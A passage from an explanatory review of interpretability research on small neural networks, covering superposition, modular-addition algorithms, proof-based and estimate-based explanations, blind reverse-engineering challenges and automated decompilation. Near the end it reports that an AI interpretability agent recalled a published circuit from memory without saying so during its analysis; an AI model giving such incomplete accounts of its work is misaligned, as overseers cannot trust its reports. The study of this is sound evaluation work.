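where N is the number of neurons. If 1,000 features are equally active, F is 1,000. If a few of them account for most of the activation, F is much smaller. A ψ above 1 indicates superposition. In toy models with known features, this measure had a correlation of 0.94 with the true amount of superposition.

For the most crowded layer of the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, Bereska and colleagues give two different values of F, 5,600 and 10,000, or about 11 and 20 features per neuron. The exact number means little because it depends on the dictionary. When the penalty on activity is weak, the count keeps growing as the dictionary grows. They recommend using the measure for comparisons. But even if the count were ten times too high, that layer would still have about one feature per neuron, whereas the modular addition network has ten output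 directions for 512 neurons.

Weight decay may explain some of the difference. In the toy model of Liu and colleagues, stronger decay weakened superposition because it shrank the vectors for less frequent features to zero. To get the strongest superposition, they had to reverse the decay so that it made small vectors grow. Language models reach strong superposition without reversed decay, and Liu and colleagues do not settle why.

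### Computation in superposition

Networks may use superposition to compute as well as to store features, carrying out more nonlinear operations than they have neurons. Such computation is harder to reverse-engineer than storage, because even after a researcher has identified every feature, many circuits still run through the same neurons.

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) shows how this could work. Suppose a network has to detect every pair of yes-or-no features that are present together, such as "the text is in French" and "the topic is football". The obvious design uses one neuron per pair, so 1,000 features require 499,500 neurons. In the paper's design, each neuron instead receives a random subset of the features and has a bias of −1, so it fires only if at least two features in its subset are on.

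To check whether both features in a pair are on, the next layer averages all the neurons that receive both. If both are on, each of those neurons outputs at least 1. If only one is on, a neuron outputs 0 unless it also receives another active feature. That is unlikely when few features are active at a time, so the average stays close to 0. Each neuron is used to check many pairs, and none has a meaning that a researcher could sum up in a phrase.

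In their most detailed theorem, where the inputs are themselves in superposition, the number of neurons required grows roughly as $\sqrt{m}$ for $m$ features, while the number of pairs grows as $m^2$. These results are about very large $m$. For inputs that are not in superposition, the number of neurons in the proof is proportional to $(\log m)^8$, which for 1,000 features is about five million, ten times as many as one neuron per pair. A better construction might need far fewer neurons at realistic sizes, but the theorem doesn't show that.

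Hänni and colleagues also prove that in a wide enough network with random weights, each pair can already be detected using a suitable weighted sum of the neurons. This makes it more plausible that training could find such circuits. It also means that reading a combination of features from a model's neurons doesn't show that the model learned to compute it.

Computing in superposition takes many more neurons than storing features in superposition. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves that for a broad class of tasks, including pairwise logic, the number of neurons needed to compute m′ outputs grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{m' \log m'}$. Storing m′ features can take as few as $\log m'$ neurons. For a million features, ignoring constants, that is about 3,700 neurons for computing and 14 for storing. A model could therefore run out of neurons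 for computing long before it runs out of neurons for storing.

### Do trained networks compute this way?

A hand-built design shows only that such circuits are possible. Elhage and colleagues trained an early example, a network with 40 neurons that learned to output the absolute values of 100 inputs. Each absolute value normally takes two neurons, one for positive inputs and one for negative, so 40 neurons would normally compute 20. When the inputs were rare enough, each neuron handled several features and the network approximated more of the absolute values. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained networks with a deliberately narrow hidden layer to detect all pairs. The networks learned dense circuits rather than the sparse wiring of the theoretical designs.

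A dispute in 2025 showed how easily such results can mislead. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun et al., 2025) had described a network that seemed to compute 100 ReLU functions with only 50 neurons. Without sharing neurons between functions, a network would get its lowest loss by computing about 50 functions properly and leaving out the rest. The trained network's loss was lower than that.

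*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2025) traces the advantage to a side effect of the design. A random embedding carried the network's inputs around the neurons and mixed a little of each input into the outputs for the others. The neurons could lower the loss by correcting this mixing, which doesn't require any clever sharing of ReLUs. The advantage grew with the amount of mixing and disappeared when the researchers removed the mixing.

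That settles what this network was doing, but not whether training can produce computation in superposition. This network didn't learn it partly because it was trained with the usual squared error, which penalizes a few large errors fairly lightly. One error of size 2 adds as much to the loss as four errors of size 1, but with a fourth-power loss it adds as much as sixteen. When researchers later removed the mixing and switched to a fourth-power loss, the 50 neurons did learn to approximate all 100 functions about equally well. Each function used five to seven neurons, and each neuron helped compute several functions.

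### Less room or more tasks

If small networks are readable because they have spare room, taking that room away should make them unreadable. Bereska and colleagues came closest to testing this, using transformers that reverse or sort short sequences. They trained some from scratch and made others with Tracr, a tool that compiles a human-written program into transformer weights. They then forced the activations through fewer and fewer dimensions.

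The compiled reversal network started with 45 dimensions and needed only about 12. As the spare dimensions disappeared, ψ rose from about 0.3 to 1, then stopped rising. With further narrowing, the networks lost features and eventually failed at the task. The sorting network showed the same pattern, with about ten features. Bereska and colleagues think this happens because the features in these tasks are active on nearly every input, so interference between them would ruin performance.

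This counts against the simplest version of the hypothesis. At ψ = 1 the networks had no room to spare, yet they still had about one effective feature per neuron. They stayed uncrowded because of the kind of features their tasks need. The same probably applies to modular addition. A network with fewer than ten dimensions would be more likely to drop a frequency than to overlap five, particularly since other runs worked with three or four.

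A second experiment in the same study shows that crowding can change while the network's size stays the same. In a network trained on addition modulo 53, the number of effective features dropped sharply just as the network began to generalize. Bereska and colleagues interpret the earlier, higher count as memorized answers in superposition. That interpretation fits the theory well, because each memorized pair matters for only one input and is therefore a rare feature.

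The other way to use up a network's spare room is to give it more tasks. *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* (2026) describes a transformer of width 128 trained on addition, multiplication and a sum of squares modulo 97 together. It generalized on them one after another, at 17,900, 24,800 and 30,500 steps. In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024), training on a mixture of similar modular operations even promoted grokking, perhaps because the tasks can share parts of the network.

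Three tasks are probably too few to fill such a network. If each needed ten directions of its own, 128 dimensions would have room for twelve tasks. *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) uses the term "superposition subspace" for the way its two- and three-task networks share parameters between tasks, not for having more features than dimensions. Neither the narrowing experiments nor the multi-task experiments measured readability. A direct test would add many tasks that each come up rarely, and repeat the full reverse engineering as the network filled up.

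Small networks can be crowded too. The pentagon network has only ten weights and five biases, yet it is in superposition, and even a 432-parameter network can have densely connected neurons that are hard to separate. Researchers can sometimes understand a crowded network anyway. They worked out most of the 50-neuron network's mechanism because each of its 100 features was one of its inputs. Elhage and colleagues likewise say they could study their toy models because they knew what the features were. In a language model, researchers have to discover the features as well as separate them, and the same interference makes it harder to read the model's weights directly.

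## How completely are the best-understood small networks understood?

Two networks can give the same answer to every input but compute it in different ways, so even for modular addition, knowing which function a network has learned is not enough to know how it computes that function.

### Clock and Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained two one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59. One was a standard transformer. The other had constant attention, so its heads gave every position the same weight and could not multiply. Both networks placed the numbers on circles and reached 100% accuracy. The standard one used the Clock algorithm, while the other used a method that Zhong and colleagues named Pizza:

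1. The embedding places a and b on a circle, as in Clock.

2. The network averages the two points. Writing $w$ for the frequency, their midpoint is

$$\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

This point lies on a line through the centre whose direction depends only on a + b. The lines for different sums divide the disc like the cuts in a pizza.

3. The ReLU neurons take absolute values, which gives opposite points on a line the same result. They also double the angle, using the approximation $|\cos t| - |\sin t| \approx \cos 2t$.

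4. The output matrix compares the result with each candidate c, for a logit of about $|\cos(w(a-b)/2)|\cos(w(a+b-c))$.

The first factor in Pizza's logit, which Clock's lacks, depends on how far apart a and b are. For example, 4 + 4, 0 + 1, 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 all equal 1 modulo 7. At the lowest frequency, Clock gives the right answer a score of 1 for every pair, while Pizza gives it 1, 0.90, 0.62 and 0.22, respectively. Pizza's score is low when the two numbers sit on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is then close to the centre, where all the slices meet.

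To test this, Zhong and colleagues cut the embeddings down to one circle at a time. In the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the logits, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. With one circle, the network got only 32.8% of pairs right, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b. With three circles, its accuracy rose to 91.4%, because pairs that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. In the standard network, accuracy did not depend on a − b.

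Across networks trained with attention between constant and normal, the learned algorithm switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock as attention grew stronger. Wider networks needed stronger attention to switch. Some networks may use both algorithms at once.

The two well-understood algorithms are established for only a minority of these networks. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers, had embeddings that passed a strict test for circles. Some of the embeddings that failed may be nearly circular. Others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms of those networks for future work.

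### One algorithm or several?

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that Clock and Pizza are two versions of one algorithm. They base their account of it on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the candidates to a set of evenly spaced numbers, called a coset, and only one number below 91 is in both sets.

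A prime modulus such as 113 has no factors besides 1 and itself, so McCracken and colleagues define approximate cosets, sets of numbers at which a wave has similar values. At frequency 14, numbers 8 apart get similar values, so a neuron at that frequency may respond to the right answer c and also to c ± 8 and c ± 16. At frequency 35, numbers 42 apart get similar values. Adding the contributions from all the frequencies gives c the highest score.

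McCracken and colleagues studied transformers and plain MLPs with one to four layers. In most of the settings they tried, they could replace neurons with simple combinations of waves and keep 100% accuracy. The number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, and they prove that this many are enough for a reasonable gap between right and wrong answers. With modulus 66, which has smaller factors, networks tended to use the frequencies that produce exact cosets.

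I think this shows a real similarity, but at a high level of description. McCracken and colleagues compare the shared template to breadth-first search, which programmers can write with different data structures. Someone who knew only the template could predict roughly how many frequencies a network will use, but not that a Pizza network cut down to one circle will fail on opposite pairs.

The template is also incomplete. An MLP with one hidden layer and no trained embedding uses every available frequency, and the number of these is about half the modulus. Adding an embedding or a second layer reduces the number used to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why. They also can't say how many neurons each frequency requires, which they consider necessary for a full understanding of the task.

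### Turning an explanation into a proof

Evidence such as explained variation doesn't make clear how much an explanation has missed. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter test, in which the explanation has to help prove that the network is accurate.

One small network reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and outputs the largest. It is a transformer with one attention head and no MLP. Researchers trained 151 copies, which averaged 99.92% accuracy. The explanation is that the head attends most to the largest number and copies it. Each increase of 1 in a number's value multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4.

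Each proof consists of a calculation that turns a network's weights into a number, and a mathematical argument that this number can never exceed the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The length of the proof is roughly the amount of calculation. The longest proof runs the network on all 16.8 million inputs. Shorter proofs use the explanation to skip cases and assume the worst case for anything it doesn't cover.

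For example, Gross and colleagues prove that the network must get a sequence right if it gets a set of simpler sequences right, each with at most three different numbers. This reduces the number of cases to check from about $64^4$ to $64^3$. Further shortcuts use the fact that attention depends almost entirely on the size of the number attended to.

| What the proof uses | Approximate operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
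|---|---|---|
| No explanation, every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| The network's division into separate paths | 34 million | 95.3% |
| The whole explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The whole explanation, with rougher bounds on attention | 2 million | 31.6% |

So a little understanding makes the proof about four million times shorter and weakens the guarantee by less than five percentage points. Shortening the proof further weakens the guarantee far more. The guarantee also depends on the quality of the explanation, even when the proof's length stays fixed. Proofs that treat attention as depending only on the size of the number gave tighter guarantees for networks in which this was closer to true. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends compact proofs for scoring explanations on both accuracy and simplicity.

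The main obstacle to a useful guarantee is small errors that seem to have no pattern. The matrix of attention scores is a product of four weight matrices. When Gross and colleagues approximated each matrix separately, the individual errors were small, but their worst-case combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. In the real network these errors mostly don't build up, and Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why.

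A guarantee of 70% therefore reflects both missing knowledge and the demand for certainty, so it doesn't mean that researchers understand 70% of the network. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work could replace worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens.

### Explanations as estimates

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded that work, takes this approach. In January 2026 it released *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. ARC treats an explanation of a network as a mechanistic estimate, which is an estimate of the network's accuracy deduced from its structure rather than from running it on samples. If a network has to choose one of ten positions, 10% is a mechanistic estimate, though a very crude one. ARC judges the quality of these estimates in two ways.

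An estimate passes one test if its average squared error is no larger than that of random sampling with the same amount of computation. This is harder than it sounds, because sampling a tiny network takes little computation. Ten thousand random inputs are enough to measure an accuracy of about 95% to within roughly 0.2 percentage points.

The other is surprise accounting, which counts coincidences in bits. A fact with a one in two chance of being true adds one bit to the total, and a fact with a one in 1,024 chance adds ten. The total includes every coincidence the explanation relies on, plus whatever remains surprising about the network's accuracy given the explanation. ARC considers a network fully understood if the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimization that training used to select the network.

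ARC has worked most on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. They are recurrent networks, which read one number at a time and update a small set of neurons, called the hidden state, after each:

$$h_{t+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{hh}h_t + W^{hi}x_t)$$

After the last number, an output matrix turns the hidden state into one logit per position. For each of three networks, ARC also used what it had learned to build a version by hand:

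| Parameters | Hidden neurons | Numbers in the list | Trained accuracy | Hand-built accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 99.99% | 100% |
| 32 | 4 | 3 | 98.5% | 99.99% |
| 432 | 16 | 10 | 95.3% | 99%, with 22 neurons |

### Ten parameters

With two numbers, the second-largest is the smaller one. The hand-built network finds it by subtraction. All its weights are +1 or −1, and its two neurons end with the values $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_0)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_0 - x_1)$, so whichever is positive shows which number is smaller.

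The trained network does nearly the same thing. The difference between its two logits is always $a_0x_0 - a_1x_1$, where $a_0$ and $a_1$ are positive coefficients that depend on which neurons are active. The patterns of active neurons divide the plane of possible inputs into six regions. In four of them, the network is always right because the coefficient that needs to be larger is larger. In the other two, perfect accuracy would require equal coefficients, and they differ by about one part in $2^{11}$ (2,048).

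That mismatch slightly tilts the boundary between the two answers, so the network gets a thin wedge of inputs wrong. The wedge contains about 1 in $2\pi \times 2^{11}$ of all inputs, or 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured error rate. This estimate takes only a few operations to calculate, while matching it by sampling would take tens of thousands of runs.

The surprise comes to about 40 bits. ARC counts 14 for checking the signs of the ten parameters and the sizes of four of them, 4 for the regions where one coefficient must be larger, and 22 for the two near-equalities. It says this total "plausibly matches" the optimization that went into the network, but it did not calculate that amount separately, so even here the verdict of full understanding rests partly on judgement.

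### From 32 parameters to 432

Checking regions one by one soon becomes impractical, since their number can grow exponentially as the list gets longer. For the 32-parameter network, ARC used approximate symmetries to handle similar cases together. The resulting estimate roughly matches the result from sampling. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this network, but is less certain of this than it is for the smaller one.

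In the 432-parameter network, ARC looked for features instead. It found that neuron 2 holds approximately the largest number before the most recent one, or zero if all the earlier numbers are negative. Neuron 4 holds the amount by which the most recent number raised that maximum. Neurons 1, 6 and 7 each compare the most recent number with a maximum, which for neurons 1 and 6 leaves out one particular earlier number.

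ARC's hand-built network calculates ten maximums for its list of ten numbers, leaving out a different number each time. These are useful for this task because leaving out the largest number gives the second-largest. In the list 1, 4, 2, for example, leaving out the 4 gives 2, while leaving out the 1 or the 2 gives 4.

However, this accounts for only five of the 16 neurons. Most of the other 11 have denser connections, and ARC could not match most of the trained neurons to those in its hand-built network. It also ignored the approximation errors, which are larger for the more complex neurons. ARC considers the explanation incomplete because it could not use its findings to produce a good estimate of the 95.3% accuracy. It has challenged other researchers to produce a mechanistic estimate for this network that matches sampling.

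The modular addition network of Nanda and colleagues has about 500 times as many parameters, so size alone doesn't explain the difference. Its weights repeat a few simple waves, which makes it much easier to summarize. Nanda and colleagues also judged their explanation by ablations and by how much variation it explained, and did not try to predict the network's accuracy without running it. The 432-parameter network might look better understood by their kind of test than by ARC's.

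### Progress since January 2026

Martin Keane took up the challenge in the discussion of ARC's post and sorted the neurons into groups such as "comparators" and "wave neurons". When the largest number comes before the second-largest, each possible gap between them produces its own pattern of comparators that ReLU sets to zero. Once the pattern is known, the rest of the calculation is linear and much easier to analyse. Keane acknowledged that his analysis was incomplete. To meet ARC's standard, an analysis would also have to deduce these patterns from the weights instead of observing them on sample inputs.

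ARC's next major result was about untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) start with random inputs that follow a bell curve and calculate how the averages, correlations and some finer statistics of the activations change from layer to layer. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, their best methods were sometimes as accurate as sampling while using less than a hundredth of the computation.

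Those networks have about 328,000 weights, so predicting the average output of a large random network is currently easier than predicting the accuracy of a tiny trained one. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026), this is because the method assumes that activations stay close to a bell curve and tracks only the simplest departures from it. Training can make particular, more complicated departures matter much more, and the method would need a way to identify them.

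By mid-2026 ARC had not solved this problem. One of its researchers wrote in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that ARC did not fully understand even one non-trivial problem in which an estimate has to account for special structure. ARC's researchers already used AI extensively, according to *Returning to ARC* (2026), a post by its executive director, but this had not removed the difficulty. The same post says that the only way to find out how often GPT-5.6, an OpenAI language model, solves simple randomly generated maths problems is to run it.

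### Simplified descriptions on new inputs

An explanation can also fail when the inputs change. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers to close brackets correctly, with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. The first layer seemed to calculate each bracket's nesting depth, and the second used that depth to find the most recent unmatched bracket.

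Researchers often reach such descriptions by keeping only the few directions in which activations vary most. Friedman and colleagues built a network simplified in this way, reducing the vectors that control the second layer's attention from 32 dimensions to as few as four. The simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets, but it often disagreed with the original on new arrangements, where the original was still almost perfect.

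Friedman and colleagues found the opposite error with another simplification, which forced the second layer to attend to a single bracket. The simplified network behaved like the original on every test except deeper nesting, where it did slightly better. A researcher who relied on it would overestimate how well the original generalizes.

They found a similar problem in four-layer transformers trained to predict the next character of Java code. Simplified attention heads matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. Deeper nesting in Java made no clear difference. The gap was largest when the network had to repeat a word from earlier in the code. On these predictions, simplifying one head, apparently an induction head, reduced agreement with the original network to 75% for Java and as low as 61% for the other languages.

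Friedman and colleagues suggest two causes. The data used to choose the directions may not include the new cases, and a feature that adds little variation on familiar inputs may be essential on others. In the bracket task, the simplified vectors seemed to capture whether the depth was odd or even but lose finer distinctions. The models were small, and the researchers simplified one component at a time, so the size of the effect in a large language model is unknown. Modular addition avoids the problem only because researchers can test every input.

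### When a partial explanation is enough

ARC's standard is much stricter than most researchers' goals. ARC's *Competing with sampling* says that almost all other interpretability research aims for a partial, human understanding. Partial understanding is arguably often enough to predict or edit a network.

Researchers can get some things right about a small network without explaining all of it. Nanda and colleagues correctly identified the directions that the modular addition network depends on, although their simple formulas did not fit every neuron. ARC could only partly explain one network, but it used ideas from that network to build another with 99% accuracy. In both cases, the researchers could check the result by running the network.

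The reply is weaker when no such check is possible. Friedman and colleagues' simplified networks looked reliable until the inputs changed, and rare failures may never appear in a sample. ARC is particularly interested in estimating the probability of such failures and says that even partial success could be useful in practice. *Low probability estimation*, an account of a talk by ARC's Jacob Hilton, describes tests on language models with one to four layers. Methods that used the models' internals estimated the probability of rare outputs better than simple sampling did, but the best methods treated the models as black boxes.

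## Can researchers recover an algorithm they were not told about?

In every case so far, including ARC's *AlgZoo*, the researchers knew the network's task function before they looked inside. Knowing the task makes the mechanism easier to find, but also makes a wrong explanation easier to believe. For example, someone who expects a network to add angles will look for circles in its embedding, but a Pizza network, which uses a different algorithm, has circles too. In a blind test, the researcher gets a trained network with no description of its task and has to work out both what it computes and how.

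### Casper's two challenges

In February 2023 Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, set two tests of this kind. Casper explained in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* (2023) that the aim was to give researchers problems they had not picked to suit their own methods. Casper invented two rules, trained one network on the labels from each rule, and published the networks. Solvers could use any tool, but to win they had to submit the rule as a program, along with a mechanistic explanation and evidence for it.

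Neither test was completely blind, because Casper gave hints. The first network was small and sorted MNIST images of handwritten digits into two classes. Casper said that it classified 95.58% of test images correctly, that one sentence could describe the rule, and that a particular image of a 1 might help. Solvers had the images but not the correct labels.

The second network was a one-layer transformer, which Casper built using much of Nanda's grokking code. It takes two numbers from 0 to 112 and outputs 0 or 1. Casper trained it on half of the pairs, and it got 97.27% of the other half right. The hints included a picture of the correct output for every pair, so solvers could see all the answers but not the program that had generated them.

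### The image classifier

Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved both challenges, the second with a reservation. Each took them about 24 working hours, plus a few days of further tests and writing by Heimersheim.

They started with the image network's last hidden layer, which has 200 neurons. When they plotted its activations along the two directions in which they varied most, the images formed a V. Images near the corner got the label 0, and images along either arm got the label 1. They then generated the input that activated each neuron most strongly. Many looked like a 1, and many others looked like a photographic negative of a 1. The hint image lay at the tip of one arm, and its negative lay along the other.

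The network has 48 neurons that detect the hidden image, 31 that detect its negative (the anti-detectors), and 121 that do nothing. The output is 1 if either group of detectors fires strongly enough, and 0 otherwise.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn wrote the rule as a similarity score, $\sum_i x_i(c_i - \tfrac12)$, where $x_i$ are the pixels of the input and $c_i$ those of the hidden image. Images with a middling score get the label 0. This matched the network's output on 96.2% of images. Casper's own program used the L1 distance, which adds up the absolute differences between pixels, and gave the label 0 to images at a medium distance from the hidden one. The two rules are nearly the same. If every pixel of the hidden image is exactly 0 or 1, then

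$$\sum_i |x_i - c_i| = \sum_i c_i - 2\sum_i x_i\left(c_i - \tfrac12\right)$$

so a high score is just a small distance. Casper confirmed that they had found the rule.

The researchers also tested the mechanism by removing each group of neurons. Setting the detectors to zero was misleading because the anti-detectors contribute a negative amount at rest. Instead, the researchers set each neuron they removed to the lowest value it took on any image. Removing the anti-detectors this way reduced the network's accuracy to chance on images that resembled the negative and barely affected it on the others. Removing the detectors had the opposite effect.

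Their strictest test was causal scrubbing, which replaces each activation with one from a different input that is equivalent according to the explanation. If the explanation is right, the output should stay the same. The output stayed the same for 93% to 94% of images, so the explanation doesn't fully account for the network's behaviour on the other 6% to 7%.

Casper called this a clear win for mechanistic interpretability but regretted the image hint, which had let one person find the rule by playing with the network, without using interpretability. Recovering the rule is therefore weak evidence that a method works, and the ablations and scrubbing are much better evidence.

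### The transformer

The second rule is much stranger. It keeps a running score for the numbers x and y, starting at zero:

1. Add 3 if $x^2$ is less than $200\sqrt{y}$.
2. Subtract 2 if $y^2$ is less than $600\sqrt{x}$.
3. Round $x^{1.5}$ down, take the remainder after dividing by 8, subtract 5, and add the result to the score.
4. If x + y is less than 133 and the score is below −3, add 5.5.
5. Output 0 if the score is negative and 1 otherwise.

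Neighbouring values of x can give quite different results under this rule. When x is 16, the output is 1 only if y is between 2 and 48, but when x is 17, the output is 1 for every y from 3 upwards.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found nothing like these steps in the weights. They first fixed each attention head's pattern at its average, and the network still labelled 92.7% of all pairs correctly, compared with 98.6% before. With attention fixed, the vector that reaches the MLP is a constant plus one contribution from x and one from y. Only two directions in it matter much. The output is therefore roughly

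$$1 \ \text{ if } \ f_1(x)+g_1(y) > t_1 \ \text{ and } \ f_2(x)+g_2(y) > t_2$$

where $f_1$, $g_1$, $f_2$ and $g_2$ are look-up tables with one entry per number, and the MLP supplies the "and". These four tables reproduce 91.5% of the full network's outputs. Under causal scrubbing of the two directions and the "and", the full network kept about 94% of its performance.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn concluded that the network had mostly memorized the shapes in Casper's picture, in compressed form, and filled in the missing pairs from their neighbours. The network never contained the squares, roots and remainders in Casper's program, so nobody could recover them from its weights. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn did not consider this a failure, because they had set out to learn what the network does, and knowing Casper's program would not help them predict its behaviour any better. Casper accepted the solution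 "with an asterisk".

### Interpolation or program induction?

Casper drew the broader conclusion that networks might mostly interpolate, which means labelling a new input by its similarity to familiar ones. The modular addition network had instead done something like program induction, in which training finds a compact procedure that generates the right answers. If interpolation is the norm, Casper argued, researchers should stop expecting to find algorithms like Fourier multiplication in other networks. They would also have less hope of learning new facts about the world by studying a network's insides, since even an excellent account of the mechanism might not reveal the rule behind the data.

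One reply is that this rule has little general structure for the network to learn. Modular addition is regular, so a network can use a few waves to handle all 12,769 pairs. The remainder in step 3 has no comparable structure that a small network could easily use, and storing one entry per number takes little capacity. Weight decay would not push the network toward Casper's formula over a table.

Parts of the formula are also impossible to recover from any network, however well it learned. The score is a whole number until step 4, so replacing 5.5 with 5 or 5.9 would not change any output.

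An algorithm can use lookup tables, and Fourier multiplication also begins with one. The transformer combines its four tables in a definite way, and they have 452 entries in total, far fewer than the 12,769 outputs they mostly reproduce. The network therefore learned a compact procedure, though it differs from the one Casper wrote.

Another researcher later examined the same transformer and disagreed about that procedure. In this account, the network stores a pattern for each value of x, such as "0, then 1, then 0", and approximates the values of y where the output switches. Attention also matters more than it had seemed. Fixing all eight heads leaves 92.9% of the outputs unchanged, but leaving two of them free raises this to 98.9%. The two accounts may be partly compatible. Still, the first explanation had done well under causal scrubbing, and a substantially different one was possible even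 though the network has only one layer.

To find out how often networks interpolate, researchers need to search many networks for programs, using the same method on each. One network trained on one arbitrary rule is not enough.

### Turning networks into programs automatically

*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes MIPS, a system that recovers algorithms from recurrent networks without being given them in advance. MIPS searches for the smallest network that can learn a task perfectly, then simplifies its weights without changing its behaviour. It then checks whether the hidden states fall into clusters that could stand for bits or whole numbers. If they do, the network is equivalent to a set of look-up tables, and MIPS searches for the shortest formulas that fit the tables and writes them in Python.

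In the network that adds two binary numbers, the hidden states form four clusters, which represent two bits, the current digit of the answer and the carry. The resulting program uses the addition method taught in school, which no one had given to MIPS.

MIPS recovered a fully correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, which saw only examples of inputs and outputs, solved 30 and missed 13 of the tasks that MIPS solved. That comparison is out of date because the language model is from January 2024, but MIPS's failures are still informative. MIPS recovered a program for running addition modulo 3 but not modulo 4, 5, 6, 7 or 8. It also failed when networks stored information in continuous quantities, as they did when tracking which number was most common. Michaud and colleagues had already excluded every task that their networks could not learn perfectly, so in these cases a network had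 learned the task but MIPS could not extract a program.

Transformers are harder, and Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) used a different method for them in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*. They first translated the whole network into a program in RASP, a family of small programming languages whose operations mirror those of a transformer. This translation is exact if layer normalization can be treated as linear. They then deleted every line that made little difference to the output and replaced learned matrices with simple operations where they could. For one four-layer network that finds the most common character in a string, the full translation would have 16,201,616 lines, but the final program has three, which count the characters and pick the most frequent.

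Huang and colleagues trained networks on inputs shorter than 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. They counted a decompilation as successful if the program gave the same answers as the network on at least 90% of inputs:

| Type of task | Network works on longer inputs | Network fails on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic, such as sorting or copying | 8 of 8 decompiled | 0 of 3 |
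| Recognizing strings that follow formal rules | 9 of 14 decompiled | 0 of 3 |

This is the best evidence on Casper's question, and it suggests that the answer depends on how well a network generalizes. Networks that generalize well beyond their training data often contain short programs, while the others seem to rely on something more tangled. The method also found an induction head in a network that copies strings, without human guidance.

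The test was only partly blind, however. The decompiler gets no description of the task, but Huang and colleagues chose tasks that earlier theory had linked to short programs, and they supplied the library of simple operations. If the decompiler finds no program, the network may still contain one, because the method can fail for technical reasons. Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that a whole language model could be written as a simple RASP program, though it might contain such programs for particular skills.

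### Puzzles for human solvers

Most later challenges have hidden less than Casper's. ARENA, a training programme for AI safety researchers, ran a monthly series whose titles revealed the task, such as "Deciphering the Sorted List Model". Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles*, which began in 2026, follow the same format. In the lab's *Max of List* (2026), researchers have to work out how two attention-only transformers find the largest number in a list. In the harder version, each number is split into two digits, so the network has to combine them first. The lab's *Count Unique Tokens* (2026) uses a network with 9,600 parameters that counts the different symbols in a sequence of ten.

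These puzzles test whether someone can find an unknown mechanism for a known task. Solvers submit a notebook explaining the mechanism, so the result depends on how convincing a reader finds the explanation. The puzzles are a useful test of skill, but solvers already know the task, which is the main advantage a blind test is meant to remove.

The trading firm Jane Street published a network of several thousand layers that outputs 0 for almost any text, and asked people to work out what it computes. Engineers had set all the weights by hand instead of training the network. The firm's account follows one solver, a student named Alex, who soon saw that the last two layers check whether 16 numbers match a fixed target. Alex spent days shrinking the rest of the network from about 2 million nodes to 75,000, then used a logic solver to reduce the problem further, but it was still too complex to solve.

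Alex made the breakthrough by reasoning that the puzzle's designer would need a function that is hard to run backwards. That suggested a hash function, a standard way to scramble data irreversibly. The layer widths repeated 32 times, which was also consistent with a hash function. Alex computed several common hashes of the same text and found that one, MD5, matched the network's internal values. Alex could then match neurons to MD5's variables, and even traced a bug that Jane Street had not known about.

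This shows how much a good guess about the task can help, even when every weight is a clean integer. But it is weak evidence about trained networks, because nobody designs those to be solvable and a person might not recognize their algorithms.

### AI agents as reverse engineers

AI agents can now do much of this work, but keeping a test blind for them is unusually hard. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, asked an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 to explain circuits that human researchers had already described. The agent appeared to do well, but when asked directly, the model could list the parts of one famous circuit from memory, down to the individual attention heads. It had not mentioned recognizing the circuit during the analysis. For other circuits, it could guess something close to the published answer without running an experiment.

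In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) used 84 small transformers instead of published circuits. The transformers' circuits are known because other researchers had trained them to follow given programs. An agent received five input-output examples and was told which components mattered, but not what the task was. It could then run its own experiments.

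| Model behind the agent | Identified the task | Chose the right role for a component | Quality of component descriptions (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 76% | 0.59 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75% | 79% | 0.58 |
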